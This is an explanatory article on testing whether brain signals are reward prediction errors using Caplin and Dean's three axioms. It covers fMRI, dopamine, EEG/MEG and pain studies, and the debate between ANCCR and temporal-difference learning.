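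The team first had to decide which cubes to count as the nucleus accumbens. They mainly identified the region by its anatomical location in each subject's brain. As a check, they also defined a region by where the signal correlated with the prize minus the lottery's expected value. This second method treats dollars as rewards, which is the kind of auxiliary assumption the axioms were meant to remove. It also risks circularity. If an experimenter picks the cubes that look most like a prediction error and then tests those same readings, noise alone will help the cubes pass. The team avoided this by using one part of the data to define the region and another to test it. Even so, this method selects a region whose signal already resembles an RPE, so the anatomical version is better evidence about the accumbens.

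They then averaged the readings over the region, converted them to a percentage change from the session's baseline, and ran a regression with a dummy variable for each of the eight possible combinations of prize and lottery. For example, one dummy marked the moments when a subject won from the lottery with a 0.25 chance of winning, and its coefficient is the estimate of δ(win, 0.25). The regression gives eight such estimates.

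This regression lets the eight estimates take any values, including ones that contradict the theory, unlike a regression on a calculated prediction error. It must still assume how blood oxygen changes over time after an event, but it assumes nothing about learning or the size of rewards.

### The nucleus accumbens

The three conditions translate into ten comparisons among the eight estimates.

| Condition | Comparisons | What an RPE requires |
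|---|---|---|
| A1 | Win against loss, at chances of winning of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | The same prize gives the larger signal all three times |
| A2 | Each pair of those three lotteries, once for wins and once for losses | Wins and losses rank the lotteries in the same order |
| A3 | Certain win against certain loss | The two signals are equal |

The accumbens passed the tests, since its signal was larger for winning than for losing whenever the outcome was uncertain, fell for both prizes as the odds of winning improved, and did not differ detectably between the two prizes when they were certain. The effects were small. In the region defined by its activity, all the estimates lay between about −0.15% and 0.15% of the baseline signal, so any two differed by at most 0.3% of baseline.

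In the same talk, Dean says both that the "axioms hold" and that the tests failed to reject the class of RPE models. The second statement is more accurate. The data can show the differences that A1 and A2 predict, but A3 predicts an equality, and a noisy experiment can easily miss a difference that exists.

The neuroscience paper found that activity in the wider striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex also satisfied the conditions. These regions are far apart and have very different functions. The amygdala, for instance, is best known for its role in fear. The insula result is valuable partly because it shows that the test rejected a signal from the same subjects in the same task. Without a rejection like this, passes in so many regions could mean that the test accepts any signal.

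### What pooling the subjects does

The team treated all the data as if they came from one person because each subject had very few trials of some kinds for a signal this small. If the five lotteries came up equally often, each subject had about 13 wins from the lottery with a 0.25 chance of winning. Pooling the 12 subjects raises that to about 150.

However, a pooled signal can pass when no individual's signal does. Imagine two subjects with the following responses:

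| | Wins, at chances of winning of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | Losses, at chances of winning of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First subject | 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second subject | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −2.5, −5, −7.5 |
| Average | 3.75, 2.5, 1.25, 0 | 0, −1.25, −2.5, −3.75 |

The odds affect the first subject's response only to wins and the second subject's response only to losses, so both violate A2. The average of their responses is exactly half the ordinary prediction error and meets every condition.

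It is much harder for pooling to make true prediction errors fail the test. Suppose every subject's signal is a prediction error that is higher for wins and falls as the odds improve. If each subject has the same weight in all eight estimates, the average must also be higher for wins and fall as the odds improve, and the signals for certain prizes must still match, because averaging preserves a pattern that all subjects share. Pooling could cause a failure only if the weights were uneven or some subjects' signals ran in the opposite direction from others'. A clear failure in this experiment is therefore stronger evidence about individual brains than a pass is.

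### Why the anterior insula failed

The anterior insula is the front part of the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain. The neuroscience paper concludes that no RPE model can account for the activity measured there. This conclusion does not depend on the learning rate, the assumed value of $5 or the use of a plain subtraction, because the three conditions hold for every version of the theory.

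Caplin, Dean, Glimcher and Rutledge suggested that the anterior insula might encode something related to salience, since unlikely wins and unlikely losses both draw attention. Such a signal would violate A1 and A2, as the unsigned error did in the worked example.

An older account of the same region had already focused on risk rather than reward. In 2008, Preuschoff, Quartz and Bossaerts proposed in *Human Insula Activation Reflects Risk Prediction Errors As Well As Risk* that the brain predicts both the size of a reward and its uncertainty, and corrects each prediction when it is wrong. They defined risk as the variance of the reward, which is the expected squared prediction error. The risk prediction error is the actual squared prediction error minus the expected one.

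In the test, 19 people played a card game. The computer drew two cards from a deck numbered 1 to 10, and before seeing either, the player bet $1 on whether the second would be higher or lower than the first. Suppose the player says "lower" and the first card is a 3. Only two of the nine remaining cards are lower, so the chance of winning is 2/9 and the expected reward is 2/9 − 7/9 = −0.56. The variance is 1 − 0.56², or about 0.69. If the player wins, the reward prediction error is 1.56. The risk prediction error is the square of that minus the variance, or 2.42 − 0.69 = 1.73. A loss gives a reward prediction error of −0.44 and a risk prediction error of 0.20 − 0.69 = −0.49.

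Activity in the anterior insula rose with the risk prediction error immediately after each card. About five seconds after the first card, activity in a slightly different part of the insula tracked the remaining risk. Preuschoff and colleagues selected the region for the fast response using only data from the first card and then checked it on the second, which is a good safeguard against circularity. On the second card, equal risk prediction errors gave similar activity. But the calculation assumes that dollars are rewards and that players work out the odds correctly, so it tests only one version of the theory.

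Both accounts predict that the insula will fail the RPE test. The table applies them to the $5 lotteries.

| Signal | Wins, at chances of winning of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | Losses, at chances of winning of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned error (salience) | 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 |
| Risk prediction error | 37.5, 0, −12.5, 0 | 0, −12.5, 0, 37.5 |

In both rows, the signal is larger for wins than for losses when the chance of winning is 0.25, but smaller when it is 0.75, which violates A1. As the chance of winning rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the signal also falls for wins and rises for losses, which violates A2. Failing the RPE test is therefore no reason to prefer salience to risk.

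Comparing an expected but uncertain outcome with a certain one can distinguish the unsigned error from the risk prediction error. Winning at a 0.75 chance should give more activity than a certain win if the insula follows the unsigned error, and less if it follows the risk prediction error. But the trials with no risk also fitted worst in the card game. Preuschoff and colleagues argue that these trials ought to be an exception, because without risk there is no prediction of risk to get wrong. This is reasonable, but it removes the comparison that would be most useful here.

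*Formalizing the Function of Anterior Insula in Rapid Adaptation* (2018) still takes it as established that the region tracks risk and surprise, which it contrasts with the signed errors that dominate modern theories of learning. The 2010 test supports the claim that the insula signal is not a signed reward prediction error, but showing that it tracks risk and surprise would require conditions beyond Caplin and Dean's three.

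### One signal or two

The accumbens result became more complicated when the team divided the response into an early and a late period and found different patterns in each. Caplin said in June 2010 that the passing result might be "the amalgamation of two separate signals" that differ in delay and size. The economics paper describes them as a positive prediction error signal for outcomes better than expected and a negative one for outcomes worse than expected. It suggests that this asymmetry may parallel the different ways people react to gains and losses.

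The two imaginary subjects above show why this matters if we treat them as two groups of cells in one brain. One group responds only to good surprises and the other only to bad ones. Neither signal is an RPE by Caplin and Dean's definition, because each ignores the odds for one of the prizes. Their sum is an RPE, and the scanner adds up the activity of the many cells in each 3 mm cube of tissue.

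The pass wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the region's activity as a whole did meet the conditions. If another part of the brain receives both signals and adds them, it can use the full prediction error. But if different parts of the brain use the two signals separately, the sum may exist only in the scanner's measurements. The fMRI data can't show which is the case, because blood oxygen responds slowly and a difference in delay could come from either the blood vessels or the cells.

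Electrodes are much faster than brain scans. Neuroskeptic's *The Search For Reward Prediction Errors in the Brain* describes a study by Max-Philipp Stenner and colleagues, who used electrodes implanted in the nucleus accumbens of six patients to record local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of the tissue around each electrode. They found no unified reward prediction error (RPE). This fits the idea of separate signals, but the evidence is limited because the study had only six patients and field potentials measure something different from both blood oxygen and dopamine. Any one of the three could carry an RPE without the others doing so.

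### Are the recovered numbers rewards and beliefs?

The numbers that the team recovered from the accumbens signal were higher for a win than for a loss, and the predicted reward was higher for lotteries with better odds. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because there were only three uncertain lotteries to rank and a random ranking would have matched the expected order one time in six.

Beyond the experiment itself, Caplin listed possible uses in economics, including a new way of observing beliefs, a direct measure of surprise and the "building blocks" of utility. Economists usually have to infer beliefs from choices, but choices also depend on tastes. A person may refuse a bet because they think it unlikely to pay or because they dislike risk.

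The theory suggests a way to infer from brain activity how likely someone thinks a win is when nobody has told them the odds. We would record the signal when they win, then find a lottery with known odds and the same prizes in which a win gives the same signal. Because an RPE falls strictly as the predicted reward rises, equal signals for the same prize mean equal predicted rewards. If better odds always predict more reward, and the matching lottery has a 0.4 chance of winning, then the person was treating the unknown lottery as a 0.4 chance too.

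The method can't distinguish a pessimistic belief from a dislike of unknown odds, because either one would lower the predicted reward and raise the signal after a win. It also works only if the region encodes a reward prediction error in the new situation, but the 2010 experiment tested only five lotteries with stated odds.

Caplin asked whether the recovered quantities are "beliefs" and "rewards" in the usual sense, and proposed looking for outside evidence: whether the numbers predict what the subject chooses, whether they behave as expected for events that are obviously rewarding, and whether numbers recovered in one situation work in another. Outside evidence is necessary because the team derived the numbers from the signal, so the fact that they reproduce it is no evidence that they measure anything else.

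Bucher and colleagues designed their project to make the first of these comparisons. In a behavioural pilot, they asked 55 people to value lotteries. When two lotteries had the same prizes, the valuations closely tracked the chance of winning. When some of the odds were unknown, people valued the lotteries as if the chance of winning were slightly lower, which Bucher and colleagues interpret as aversion to ambiguity. When the prizes differed, the valuations also showed how much each person disliked risk. The project's description gives no brain results because the scanning was still under way. The researchers plan to compare these preferences and beliefs with the ones inferred from the ventral striatum. Agreement would be some evidence that the numbers recovered from the brain measure preferences and beliefs. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, since the error could be in the inference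 from the brain, the inference from the choices, or the assumption that the region encodes an RPE at all.

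## Which other signals have passed or failed the test?

The 2010 scans showed that blood oxygen in the nucleus accumbens meets Caplin and Dean's conditions, but blood oxygen is only an indirect sign of dopamine. Hart (2012), in *Neural Representation of Economic Parameters by Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine itself in the same region in rats. Robb Rutledge and Paul Glimcher, from the 2010 team, also worked on the experiment, which appeared in a journal in 2014.

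### Dopamine release in rats

Hart measured dopamine with fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, a method meant to track chemical messengers outside cells in real time (Robinson, Hermans and colleagues). The experimenter places a thin carbon fibre in the brain and repeatedly sweeps its voltage up and down. Dopamine at the fibre's surface loses electrons at a characteristic voltage, producing a small current proportional to the amount of dopamine. The shape of the current across the sweep helps to distinguish dopamine from other substances. Hart took ten readings a second and discarded those that probably contained something besides dopamine and changes in acidity.

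The prizes were four food pellets and one food pellet. A "rich" lever gave four pellets with probability 0.75 and one pellet otherwise, and a "poor" lever had the opposite odds. In a later version of the task, each lever always gave the same prize, which supplied the certain outcomes that A3 needs. If pellets measure reward, the prediction errors are as follows:

| Lever | Average pellets | Error after four pellets | Error after one pellet |
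|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 3.25 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| Poor | 1.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Always four | 4 | 0 | cannot occur |
| Always one | 1 | cannot occur | 0 |

Hart trained each rat until it reliably preferred the rich lever, because rats can't be told the odds. The rats chose that lever on 72% of free choices when the prizes were uncertain and 85% when they were certain, so they evidently knew which lever was better. They may not have known the exact odds, but the test requires only a stable expectation for each lever. Four of the eight rats that received implants finished the experiment, with six usable electrodes among them.

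The test also requires a single number for each response, and Hart used the average dopamine reading over a 1.1-second window. To avoid biasing the result through the choice of window, Hart positioned it using separate data, 58 recordings of pellets that arrived without warning before a session. The response to those pellets most often peaked at 2.0 seconds, so Hart centred the window there.

The signal passed in that window. Each electrode gave two comparisons for A1, one per lever, and four pellets released more dopamine than one in all 12. Each also gave two comparisons for A2, one per prize. The poor lever gave the larger signal in 10 of those 12, as it should if the rats expected less from it. Hart puts the probability of 10 or more successes in 12 by chance at 0.02, but that treats the 12 comparisons as independent, and they come from six electrodes in four rats. The averages across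 electrodes showed the same four differences, all statistically significant. When the prizes were certain, four pellets gave a larger signal than one at four electrodes and a smaller signal at two, and the average difference was not significant (p = 0.48).

The dopamine signal passes the test only briefly. Hart repeated the analysis with 118 windows of different lengths and positions within the first five seconds, and only those centred at 2.0 or 2.1 seconds had at least ten successes on both A1 and A2. In some windows before 1 second and after 2.5 seconds, the two certain prizes produced different signals, which violates A3. So the finding applies to only one phase of the dopamine response, and a cell that responded to dopamine over a longer period would receive a mixture of phases.

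Hart's data also bear on the older question of whether dopamine encodes negative prediction errors. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing rate can rise much more than it can fall. In 2005 Bayer and Glimcher found that firing rates tracked positive prediction errors but not negative ones, and suggested that a second system might carry the negative errors. A later analysis found that the length of the pause in firing did track negative errors. Because dopamine takes time to clear, its concentration might combine the effects of bursts and pauses, and so reflect both positive and negative errors.

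Hart found that dopamine rose by 0.037 units of current for each extra pellet of positive error and fell by 0.040 for each pellet of negative error, so the coding looks symmetric. But each estimate has a standard error of about 0.025, so neither slope on its own is clearly different from zero, and a large difference between them could have gone undetected. Unlike the three conditions, the comparison also assumes that reward is proportional to the number of pellets.

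Symmetry seems to depend on the task, since another experiment in the same dissertation gave a different result. In that experiment, a cue predicted a reward with a fixed probability and the rats did not have to press anything. The slope was 0.56 for positive errors and 0.11 for negative errors, the latter not detectably different from zero. Hart suggests that the errors may have been larger in that task, beyond the range in which dopamine can fall. Another possibility is that getting nothing differs in kind from getting a small reward.

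### Faster signals in the human brain

Voltammetry, like fMRI, registers reward over seconds, so it too can merge events that the brain handles separately. *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials* (Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues, 2015) reports the faster accumbens recordings mentioned earlier, from six patients with epilepsy. One patient's recordings were too noisy to use. On each of 200 trials, the patient accepted or refused a gamble with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. The amounts, and therefore the expected value, varied between trials.

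In all five remaining patients, the response to the outcome correlated with the calculated prediction error. Stenner and colleagues then tested together whether the patient won or lost, the amount won or lost, and the expected value of the gamble. For the voltage response that followed each outcome, winning or losing explained the correlation, and neither the amount nor the expected value had a detectable effect. Any signal that separates wins from losses will correlate with prediction error in such a task, because every win is better than expected and every loss is worse.

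One patient was an exception, with a fast oscillation (30 to 80 cycles a second) that rose with the amount won and fell with the expected value, as an RPE should. Oddly, his choices showed no sign of depending on expected value. He accepted 77% of the favourable gambles and 75% of the unfavourable ones.

This is a weaker kind of failure than the anterior insula's in 2010. A signal that follows only the reward received fails only A3, which the study could not test because no gamble had a certain prize. The evidence against an RPE is therefore only that the study found no effect of expectation, with between 132 and 186 usable trials per patient. Three patients did show activity related to expected value, but before the outcome appeared. Stenner and colleagues raise the possibility that the accumbens processes expectation first and outcome later. A scanner that adds up several seconds of activity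 could then record a prediction error that never exists at any one moment, and the two results could both be correct.

Talmi and colleagues recorded electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) simultaneously from 17 people who gambled to win or lose £1. EEG measures voltages on the scalp, and MEG measures the magnetic fields that the brain's electrical activity produces outside the head. Both follow changes over milliseconds. The 540 trials gave about 45 cases of each combination of outcome and probability.

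One purpose was to examine the feedback-related negativity, a well-known EEG response about a quarter of a second after someone learns a result. Researchers usually calculate it by subtracting the response to wins from the response to losses. The gap is larger when outcomes are unlikely, and many take this as the mark of a prediction error. But a gap can behave correctly when its two parts do not. In the table, the second signal is invented:

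| Probability of the outcome that occurred | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, wins | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Prediction error, losses | −7.5 | −5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Invented signal, wins | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Invented signal, losses | −18 | −12 | −6 | 0 |

The gap between wins and losses is 15, 10, 5 and 0 for both signals, but the invented signal violates A2 because, when the chance of winning goes from 0.25 to 0.75, its value rises from −3 to −1 for wins and falls from −6 to −18 for losses.

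The real EEG signals had the same fault. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the outcome, the responses to wins and to losses both rose with the probability of the outcome that had occurred, when they should have moved in opposite directions. The feedback-related negativity otherwise looked as it had in earlier studies, and was again sensitive to the odds. Talmi and colleagues do not consider the failure conclusive, because other brain responses at the same moment may have masked the true pattern.

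The MEG data contained a signal that satisfied the axioms about 320 milliseconds after the outcome. Separate responses to winning or losing and to probability appeared earlier, at around 200 milliseconds, which would make sense if the brain combines the two afterwards. The problem is how the team found the later signal. Not knowing where or when to look, they searched the whole sensor map between 100 and 600 milliseconds. They kept places where probability affected wins and losses differently at p < 0.005, without correcting for the number of places searched, and removed those where certain wins and certain losses differed at p < 0.05.

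If the map amounted to 1,000 independent comparisons, about five would pass the first filter by chance. The second filter would remove almost none of these, since 95% of comparisons in pure noise show no significant difference. The follow-up tests used the same recordings as the search, so their p-values are too favourable.

Even with this help, the signal passed only weakly. No two neighbouring probabilities gave significantly different responses. Wins and losses differed when the outcome had a probability of 0.25 or 0.5, but not 0.75. Only the comparison at 0.5 tests A1, because a win with a 0.25 chance and a loss with a 0.25 chance come from different lotteries. Talmi and colleagues say the result needs corroboration. The safeguard is to split the data, as the 2010 team did, or to fix the window in advance, as Hart did. It matters just as much for anyone who searches the many features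 of an artificial network.

### Shocks and pain

The conditions also apply to unpleasant prizes. If a signal is a prediction error for electric shocks and is higher after a shock than after no shock, it should be lower after either outcome when a shock was more likely.

Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026), in *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, looked for this pattern in the body: in the skin's electrical conductance, the size of the pupil, the interval between heartbeats and the depth of breathing. They first pooled eight earlier experiments with 264 people, who saw one cue that led to a shock half the time and another that never did. Two of the four body signals gave a very clear result:

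| Outcome | Signed error | Unsigned error | Skin conductance and breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock after the 50% cue | +0.5 | 0.5 | Largest |
| No shock after the 50% cue | −0.5 | 0.5 | Middle |
| No shock after the safe cue | 0 | 0 | Smallest |

A signed prediction error should be lowest when an expected shock fails to arrive. Skin conductance and breathing instead moved in the same direction as after a real shock, only less. Surprise could explain the shared direction, but not why the shock had a much larger effect at even odds, when a shock and its absence are equally surprising. Pupil size and heart period changed direction over time and fitted neither a signed prediction error nor surprise.

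Caplin and Dean's conditions do not forbid the order in the last column. A signal could show that order if its predicted shock were lower for a 50% chance of a shock than for a guarantee of none, just as the predicted reward of the earlier signal fell as the odds of winning improved. Liu and colleagues exclude this by linking A1 and A2, so that any outcome that raises the signal when it happens must lower the signal when it is expected. That seems a sensible addition, since few people would call a signal without this property a prediction error.

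Liu and colleagues' new experiment used 29 people and three cues, with shock probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%. All four body signals again distinguished a shock from no shock, but the probability of a shock had almost no effect on them, and only one of 24 comparisons between probabilities was significant. In simulations of skin conductance with the same number of people, the analysis detected a 20% difference every time, so the experiment is unlikely to have missed a large effect on skin conductance. Liu and colleagues could not test A3 in either data set, because no cue always led to a shock. They also point out that a prediction error could exist in the brain without showing in sweat or pupils.

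The main evidence for such a signal in the brain comes from a 2014 experiment with painful heat. The analysis covered 23 people, who chose between two options on 150 trials while each option's chance of causing pain drifted up and down. Activity in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps control pain, met all three conditions. It was higher after pain than after no pain, and it fell for both outcomes as pain became more expected, though these declines were only just significant (p = 0.044 and p = 0.048). The ventral striatum, the main region in the reward studies, responded to neither pain nor expectation.

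That test relied on more assumptions than the 2010 one. Because the odds kept changing, the researchers used a fitted learning model to estimate what each person expected. They counted the outcomes that were most predictable under the model as fully expected, though few if any were certain.

Two of those researchers returned to the question in *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* (Jepma, Roy and colleagues, 2022), which studied 83 people and included 74 in the scan analysis. Largely separate regions responded to the two kinds of surprise. Unexpected pain activated regions including the amygdala and parts of the insula and brainstem, while the unexpected absence of pain activated regions in the frontal and parietal cortex. A region whose activity varied with the odds after only one of the two outcomes would violate A2. This separation resembles the suggestion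 that the 2010 accumbens result combined two signals, one for good surprises and one for bad. Jepma and colleagues also mention another group's pain-avoidance study in which the periaqueductal gray behaved differently. Its activity rose with expected pain when no pain came, but did not vary with expectation when pain did come.

*Asymmetric representation of aversive prediction errors in Pavlovian threat conditioning* (Ojala, Tzovara and colleagues, 2022) used a cleaner design and found no signal that met the conditions, either across the whole brain or in regions chosen beforehand. Its 21 participants saw four cues, which were followed by a shock 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the time. The two extreme cues made A3 testable, and the analysis did not need a learning model. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex varied with the probability of a shock when none came, but not when one did.

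Ojala and colleagues conclude that learning about threats may not rely on a single region that encodes a signed error for all outcomes. This need not contradict the 2014 result, since people in that experiment could act to avoid the pain and Ojala's participants could not. Ojala's sample was also small for such a demanding search. Each person saw the 33% cue 44 times in the main phase, so they received only about 15 of the least expected shocks.

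Later pain studies agree with the 2010 finding that the insula carries no ordinary signed prediction error, but they suggest that it may not simply register surprise either. *Functional dissociation of stimulus intensity encoding and predictive coding of pain* compared several formulas for prediction error and found that an asymmetric one best fitted the anterior insula, which responded differently to unexpectedly strong pain and to the unexpected absence of pain. In *The human insula processes both modality-independent and pain-selective learning signals*, Horing and Büchel (2022) taught 47 people to associate cues with painful heat or loud sound. They found some learning signals in the insula that were common to heat and sound, and others that were specific to pain. The common signals could reflect surprise, but surprise alone would not explain the pain-specific ones.

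The dopamine result in rats does not extend easily to unpleasant events. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction*, rats heard tones followed by noise at 80 or 96 decibels. After each tone, one of the two volumes was unlikely. Dopamine in the accumbens did not differ detectably between the volumes after either tone. If the louder noise was worse for the rats, an RPE should have been lower after it.

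### When the prediction is no difference

The table sets out the verdicts on each condition.

| Signal | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine release in rats | Met | Met | No difference found |
| Field potentials in the human accumbens | Wins and losses differ | No reliable effect of expectation | Not tested |
| MEG signal at 320 milliseconds | Met at even odds | Weakly met | No difference found |
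| EEG signals for wins and losses | Wins and losses differ | Violated | Little difference |
| Skin conductance and breathing | Shock and no shock differ | Wrong direction | Not tested |
| Periaqueductal gray in pain avoidance | Met | Met | No difference found |

No signal here met A1 and A2 but failed A3. Perhaps any signal that meets the first two is a real prediction error, but the statistics would produce the same A3 results even if that were false.

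A1 and A2 predict differences, which noise makes harder to detect. If four independent comparisons each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all four succeed only 41% of the time. A3 predicts no difference, and most studies count a non-significant result as a pass, so noise makes A3 easier to pass. Talmi and colleagues say of A3 that it is "never possible to test it empirically", because no experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero.

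It would be a mistake to drop the condition, because some plausible signals fail nothing else. Suppose that a brain region subtracts only half of the expected reward. For a win or loss of 5, it would give these values:

| Chance of winning | Signal for a win | Signal for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot occur | −2.5 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | −3.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | −6.25 |
| 1 | 2.5 | cannot occur |

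The signal is always higher for wins than for losses, and it falls for both as the odds improve, so it would pass a test that required only clear effects of prize and odds. Only the certain prizes, at 2.5 and −2.5, show that it isn't a reward prediction error. An animal that learned from this signal would keep revising its estimate after rewards it had predicted perfectly.

Hart's experiment could easily have missed a signal that subtracts only half the expected reward. When the prize was uncertain, the difference between the responses to four pellets and to one was about 2.1 times its standard deviation across the six electrodes. For a signal that subtracts half the expectation, that difference should be half as large when the prize was known in advance. If the standard deviation was similar in both versions of the task, a test with six electrodes would miss a difference that small about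 half the time.

When a prize is guaranteed, the subject knows the result before it appears, so the prediction error occurs earlier, when the gamble comes on the screen. In Talmi's data, the MEG response to guaranteed outcomes looked like noise. The theory predicts this, but a subject who had stopped paying attention would produce the same response.

An equivalence test checks whether a difference is too small to matter, because data cannot show that it is exactly zero. The researcher chooses the largest negligible difference in advance, and the signal passes only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin on either side of zero. With this test, noisy data make a signal less likely to pass because they widen the interval.

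If we set the margin for Hart's data at the smaller of the two effects of the odds, 1.09 standard deviations, the signal narrowly fails, even though that margin is generous. The interval for the certain prizes, calculated from the published t-statistic, runs from about −0.51 to 1.13. The choice of margin is a matter of judgement, and anyone who makes it after seeing the data can get whichever verdict they like.

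A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Here one hypothesis is that there is no difference, and the other is that there is a difference of some typical size s, measured in standard deviations. If we treat the standard deviation as known and assume a bell-shaped spread of possible differences around zero, the factor in favour of no difference is approximately

√(1 + ns²) × exp(−(t²/2) × ns²/(1 + ns²))

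where n is the number of electrodes or people and t is the usual test statistic. With s = 1, Hart's six electrodes and t of 0.76 give about 2.1, so the data favour equality by only two to one. Even a measured difference of exactly zero would have given no more than √7, or 2.6. With 100 electrodes, it would have given 10. Unlike a non-significant result, then, a Bayes factor gives little credit to a small experiment. It does depend on s, and a researcher who assumes implausibly large differences will find it easy to favour equality.

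The 2014 pain study did report Bayes factors. In the periaqueductal gray, which passed the test, they favoured equal responses to predictable pain and predictable absence of pain by 5.5 to 1. They favoured equal responses by 7.1 to 1 in the ventral striatum, which had not responded to anything in the task. Equal responses are therefore evidence for a prediction error signal only if the region responds to other events in the task.

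## Has passing the test settled what dopamine does?

The argument over dopamine continued after Hart's experiment because Caplin and Dean's conditions concern only the moment when a lottery pays out. They do not cover the response to an earlier cue, changes in the signal during learning, bursts of dopamine when the animal moves, or the signal's effects on the rest of the brain. Researchers have disagreed about all of these since 2020.

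### Prediction errors or causal associations?

The most direct challenge came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In their model, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), an animal learns which cues come before rewards, whereas in TD learning it learns how much reward follows a cue. When something important happens in the model, such as the arrival of food, dopamine marks it as an event whose cause is worth finding, and the animal searches its memory for cues that preceded it more often than expected by chance.

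The two kinds of association can differ a great deal. If a tone comes before every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the probability of a tone given a reward is 1, while the probability of a reward given a tone is 0.1. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

An animal can therefore store the backward probability and calculate the forward one when it needs a prediction.

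In simulations, ANCCR reproduces the classic dopamine responses to the size and probability of a reward, so a signal that follows ANCCR might well meet A1 and A2. It is less clear whether the signal would meet A3, because ANCCR predicts some response even to a fully expected reward that comes after a delay. That response is consistent with A3 if it is the same for every prize, but not if it grows with the size of the prize. Hart's experiment was too small to tell which is the case.

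Jeong and colleagues looked for situations in which the two theories disagree. They ran eleven tests on mice, measuring dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens with a fluorescent sensor. Four of the tests give the flavour:

| Experiment | TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice new to experiments get sugar water at random times | Response to sugar falls slightly | Response rises | Rose in every mouse |
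| Delay between tone and sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to tone shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Sugar stops following the tone | Response to tone disappears as mice stop licking | Response persists | Persisted |
| Two cues precede sugar, and light silences dopamine neurons from the second cue onward | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

The first result is the hardest to reconcile with RPE. The first drops of sugar should be the most surprising, and the error should shrink as the mouse learns to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to learn that sugar was good. Dean suggested that when odds are learned, a better history should lower the current signal. The result also violates this condition if a spell with no sugar counts as a worse history than a spell with some.

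However, the TD predictions in the table depend on what the animal treats as its current state, and Jeong and colleagues concede that there is "unlimited flexibility" in choosing these states. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, the neuroscientist Joe Paton argues that the results may falsify one instance of the RPE model but "fall far short" of falsifying the whole class. Caplin and Dean drew the same distinction between a misspecified model and a fundamentally wrong one. Vijay Namboodiri, who led the work on ANCCR, accepts Paton's point but replies that no single instance of the model explains all the known results. His complaint seems fair, because a class of models can survive every experiment if its defenders can choose a new member each time.

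### The reply from temporal-difference learning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment in which ANCCR should fail. Mice learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time. The experimenters then added water on trials that had previously been blank. One group received it without warning, and another received it after a new odour, C. Both groups received the same amount of extra water, and for both, odour A now preceded half of all rewards instead of all of them.

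Only the mice that got water without warning licked less after odour A. Their dopamine response to the odour also fell considerably, while the other group's fell less. If the backward association were what mattered, both groups should have licked less.

TD learning can explain the difference through the value of waiting. Suppose odour A has a discounted value of 0.7 and the state just before it has a value of 0.1. The error at odour A is then 0.6. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the error falls to 0.3, even though odour A predicts water as well as before. When odour C announces the extra water, much of the expectation attaches to odour C, so waiting gains less value.

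This explanation works only if the model has suitable states. If it has no states between trials, it predicts no change in either group. If it assumes the mouse can time the whole task perfectly, it predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues built a version by hand between these extremes that fitted the data. They then trained artificial networks by TD learning, and the networks developed similar states on their own. This makes it less likely that the researchers simply chose states to suit the data. A commentary in the same journal issue, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interpreted the study as reaffirming the TD account.

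The ANCCR researchers replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). They argue that mice may treat different cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. When odour C precedes the extra water, every reward still follows some odour, which preserves the general association between odours and water and slows the mice's loss of interest in odour A. With this assumption, ANCCR also fits Qian's results. They note that Qian's mice learned about the second rewarded odour very quickly, as expected if the mice generalized from the first.

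So each theory can explain its rival's best experiment by adding an assumption about how mice represent the task. Another challenge comes from *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, which reports that the amount mice learn from each pairing of cue and reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, mice learn ten times as much from each one, and about the same amount in an hour. A TD model with a fixed learning rate for each trial would predict more learning from more pairings.

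### Errors about things other than reward

Some researchers accept that dopamine carries prediction errors but doubt that the errors are only about reward. In the simplest TD theory, which psychologists call model-free, a burst of dopamine adds value to whatever came before it. The animal finds the earlier cue good in itself, without knowing what the cue leads to. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, tested this by activating dopamine neurons artificially while rats learned. The rats learned what followed the cues that came before the burst, whether a reward or another neutral cue, but those cues did not gain value of their own.

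This is compatible with passing A1 to A3, because the conditions concern what makes the signal larger or smaller, not what the animal learns from it. But they could reveal a signal that responds to unexpected sensory features. Suppose a rat likes vanilla and chocolate milk equally. If dopamine responds to an unexpected flavour, chocolate gives the larger signal when vanilla is likely, and vanilla does when chocolate is likely, which violates A1. The tests so far used different amounts of money or food, so a signal that also responded to changes in flavour could have passed them.

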